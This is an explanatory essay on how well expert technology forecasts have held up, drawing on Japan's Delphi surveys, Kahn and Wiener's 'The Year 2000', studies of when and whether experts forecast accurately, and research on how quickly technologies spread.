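The panels could call a topic "fully realized", "partially realized" or "not realized". "Partially realized" meant either that only some of the things in the topic had happened, or that the topic had come true from some points of view but not all. This category could include both an invention that worked perfectly in a few hospitals and one that half worked everywhere.

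The panels also did not compare the forecast year with the actual one, because the actual year was often too hard to determine. A topic that the experts of 1971 expected in 1980 counted as realised even if it came in 2008. The 70% therefore measures whether the topics happened by 2009, not whether the dates were right. Topics from different surveys had also had unequal time to happen, since the first survey's horizon had passed nine years earlier and the fifth's was still eleven years away.

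Yokoo found that older surveys have a larger share of fully realised topics, but that the unrealised 30% does not shrink. She concludes that the unrealised topics either need many decades or have become obsolete or meaningless. The 30% is about as close as a survey's outcomes can come to an estimate of the probability that a topic is never realised, but it is only an upper limit because some of these topics may still be realised.

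The "partially realized" category matters most for the claims about early success. Between 20% and 30% of the topics that experts had expected after the assessment date were already at least partially realised by then. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the fifth survey that came more than five years early, and the panels judged all of them only "partially realized". One is space tourism around the Earth, which the survey had expected in 2016. The first paying tourist reached the International Space Station in 2001, so the rating makes sense if trips by a handful of millionaires count as partial realisation. Another is that human efforts would bring the Earth's heat budget into balance, and it is hard to see what had happened by 2009 to justify even a partial rating.

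A third example is an interface that directly connects a brain and a computer. The 1992 experts and the RAND science panel both forecast it for 2020, and the 2009 judges accepted the 1992 version as partly realised. RAND's version could not have been accepted so easily, because it included the extension of intelligence. Only the 1992 forecast therefore looks too cautious, and the reason is the difference in wording.

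Success also varied by field, and was high in health, medicine, the environment and security but low in transport and energy. In life science, 29 of the 46 topics that experts had placed after 2010 were realised or partly realised by the end of 2009, compared with only one or two such topics in energy and in space. Yokoo warns against assuming that anything in biology must take a long time. The figures might also mean that biological topics are easier to realise in part, since a therapy that helps a few patients counts as a partial success and an unfinished power station does not.

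### Dates that kept moving

Some topics returned in survey after survey because nothing had happened. The prevention of metastasis, the spread of a cancer to other parts of the body, is the clearest case:

| Survey | Forecast year | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 years |
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 | 17 and 21 years |
| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 | 15 and 18 years |
| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 | 15 and 19 years |
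| 2009 | 2023 | 14 years |

Three of the surveys have two dates because they asked experts in two fields. The wording also changed a little, and the 2009 survey asked about a drug. Even so, after 32 years of research, experts predicted about as long a wait for the treatment as they had at the start.

This isn't necessarily a mistake. If an expert believes that a breakthrough is equally likely in any year, the median wait stays the same no matter how many years pass without one. But if an expert sees some chance of "never", the wait should lengthen as those years pass. In the earlier worked example, the median wait grows from 21 years to 30 after 15 years without the event. The waits implied by the Japanese dates did not lengthen. Either new discoveries kept making up for the lost time, or the experts gave dates assuming that a treatment would come.

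Solar cells show how the stage a topic asks about affects whether it is realised. The first survey asked when materials would convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. The experts forecast 1984, and the panels judged the topic realised. Later surveys asked when large amorphous silicon cells of that efficiency would be in practical use. The forecasts of 1998 and 2004 both failed. Ordinary solar panels now exceed 20%, but they use crystalline silicon, which the later topic excluded.

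The forecast for electronic newspapers failed in the same way. In the fourth survey, experts expected newspapers broadcast by satellite or ground transmitters, with scrambling to protect subscriptions, to be in widespread use by 2001. The panels judged this unrealised and gave low need as the reason. By 2009 millions of people were reading newspapers on the web. RAND's automation panel had made a similar forecast about newspapers printed at home by remote facsimile. The forecasters correctly predicted the demand but not the technology that would meet it. In Yokoo's account of the fourth and fifth surveys, a rival technology was a reason for failure in around 30% of the unrealised topics. An expert's "never" may therefore mean that people will not want the result or that they will get it some other way, and a planner in a newspaper company would have needed to know which.

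The assessment can't show whether experts date the technical or the social stage more accurately, because each topic in the first five surveys specified a single stage and the panels didn't check the years. Other evidence is indirect. In the first two surveys, which had many topics with a social side, social problems and lack of need made up a relatively large share of the reasons for failure. Technical problems became more dominant in later surveys, which may reflect the choice of topics more than any change in the world. Yokoo and Koshiba found that in the tenth survey the dates for social implementation were among those that changed most when the same experts answered again. Experts who readily revise a date probably hold it less firmly, but the date can still turn out to be right.

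Standards may also rise after a technology arrives. Yokoo's list includes a topic on emergency medical care from every early survey except the fourth, and Japan has largely built the systems those topics described. Yet the ninth survey included emergency care again, as part of a regional health system that could adapt to local differences, with a forecast date of 2021. Yokoo suggests that such topics return because society changes and the existing system becomes inadequate. A forecast of widespread use that relies on words like "appropriate" may therefore never be permanently true.

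### "The Year 2000"

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Later judges of these forecasts had to decide many of the same questions about use that arise with survey forecasts, although the list didn't come from a survey. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) relies on an assessment by Richard Albright, who asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 meant "a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized", 2 meant a good one that had materialised, 3 meant "not yet", and 4 and 5 meant two degrees of error. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, and so counted as accurate.

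One of the four best-rated forecasts was "pervasive business use of computers". "Pervasive" sets no clearer threshold than "widespread", but the forecast was still easy to judge because by 2000 computers were so common in business that they would have passed almost any threshold. The judges agreed least about forecasts such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, where something that might qualify appears every decade. Vague wording makes a forecast hardest to judge when a technology is partly adopted, as it is for most of the time it takes to spread.

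The scale also mixes whether a forecast came true with how impressive it was. Suppose that five of the eight judges think an innovation has materialised and three answer "not yet". If the five think the forecast remarkable, the average is 1.75 and it passes. If they think it merely good, the average is 2.4 and it fails, even though the innovation is equally common in both cases. Averaging also hides the difference between an innovation that was late and a forecast that the judges thought was wrong, although the scale had separate ratings for them.

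Kahn and Wiener wrote that some responsible people thought each innovation on their main list had "a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser thinks they meant that 90% to 95% of the list would come true. He cites their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That allows chances of up to 83%, so the innovations on the main list should have been even more likely.

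On this reading, the forecasts were very overconfident. If Kahn and Wiener had given each innovation a 92.5% chance and 45% came true, their average Brier score would be about 0.47. They would have scored 0.25 by giving every innovation a 50% chance. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which "great likelihood" meant between 65% and 90%. At 75% for each innovation, the score is still about 0.34.

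He cautions that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 innovations, so we cannot know how much better anyone else would have done. Japan's 70% includes partial successes and has no deadline for each topic, so the gap between it and the 45% does not show that the Japanese experts were better forecasters.

### Being right about whether and right about when

In an experiment by Parenté and colleagues, Delphi rounds improved forecasts of when events would happen but not of whether they would. This is the most direct evidence that forecasting when and forecasting whether are separate skills. Rowe and Wright cite the experiment among studies that compared Delphi groups with groups whose members answered again without seeing anyone else's views. In those studies, feedback made no difference or did harm. Any improvement in the dates may therefore have come from answering a second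 time rather than from seeing other members' views.

Rowe and Wright don't think this counts against feedback in general. Most such experiments used students and gave them only averages, without the reasons behind them. In Rowe and Wright's own experiment, forecasts improved most when people saw one another's reasons but no averages. Reasons matter particularly for "never" answers. If a panel learns that the 30% of its members who answered "never" expect a cheaper rival to take the market, the others can check whether such a rival exists, which they couldn't do if they saw only the percentage.

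Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared forecasts made by different methods. Expert forecasts had the highest number of events that came true, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. This is compatible with the previous finding, although the two look opposite, because experts could be good at predicting "whether" from the start, so that further rounds improved little.

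A high success rate doesn't prove that experts are good at judging whether an event will happen, because nearly all the forecasts will come true if a panel lists only very likely events. A proper test would also include events that experts expected not to happen, to see whether fewer of those did. Surveys that drop unlikely items, as RAND's weapons panel did, discard the data needed for this test.

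Researchers also disagree about whether forecast dates tend to be too early. Fye et al. found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. Kreling, in *Should we trust the oracle?*, went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi survey and found its forecasts over-optimistic and many of the contributors disillusioned. Part of the disagreement may arise because nobody can measure the exact error of a forecast date until the event happens. An analyst who counts only events that have happened will include the satellites, which came one year late, but omit fusion power, which is already forty years late. The errors will then look more balanced than they are.

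### How long technologies take to spread

Research on how technologies spread after their first use provides a check on the gap that experts expect between first and widespread use. In 1961 the economist Edwin Mansfield measured how fast twelve innovations, including diesel locomotives and continuous mining machines, spread among large American firms in coal, steel, brewing and railways. After the first firm adopted an innovation, it took an average of 7.8 years for half of the major firms to adopt it. This time ranged from less than a year to 15 years, and several of the innovations took more than two decades to reach every major firm.

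The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn reported a much longer lag in 2010. They studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter lags for newer ones. This is compatible with Mansfield's result because the two studies measured different periods. Mansfield measured the time from the first use of a machine by a firm in an industry until half of the large firms used it. Comin and Hobijn measured the time from a technology's invention until it reached a given country, where it may still be rare.

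Yokoo reports that experts in Japan's ninth survey expected a drug against metastasis by 2023 and its general clinical use by 2032, a gap of nine years. They expected cheap, efficient thin-film solar cells by 2019 and their general use by 2027, a gap of eight. Both gaps are close to Mansfield's average, which would be reasonable for large firms in one rich country but optimistic for small firms, households or the world as a whole. The comparison is rough because two topics can't show how experts usually answer, and the survey sets no threshold for "general use" that could be compared with Mansfield's threshold of half.

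All twelve of Mansfield's innovations spread, so his average of 7.8 years applies only to technologies that do. It leaves out cases like Concorde, which carried paying passengers from 1976 to 2003, though supersonic travel never became common. An analyst who expects the first household robot in 2031 and adds 7.8 years to estimate when such robots will be widespread has assumed that they will spread, as diesel locomotives did.
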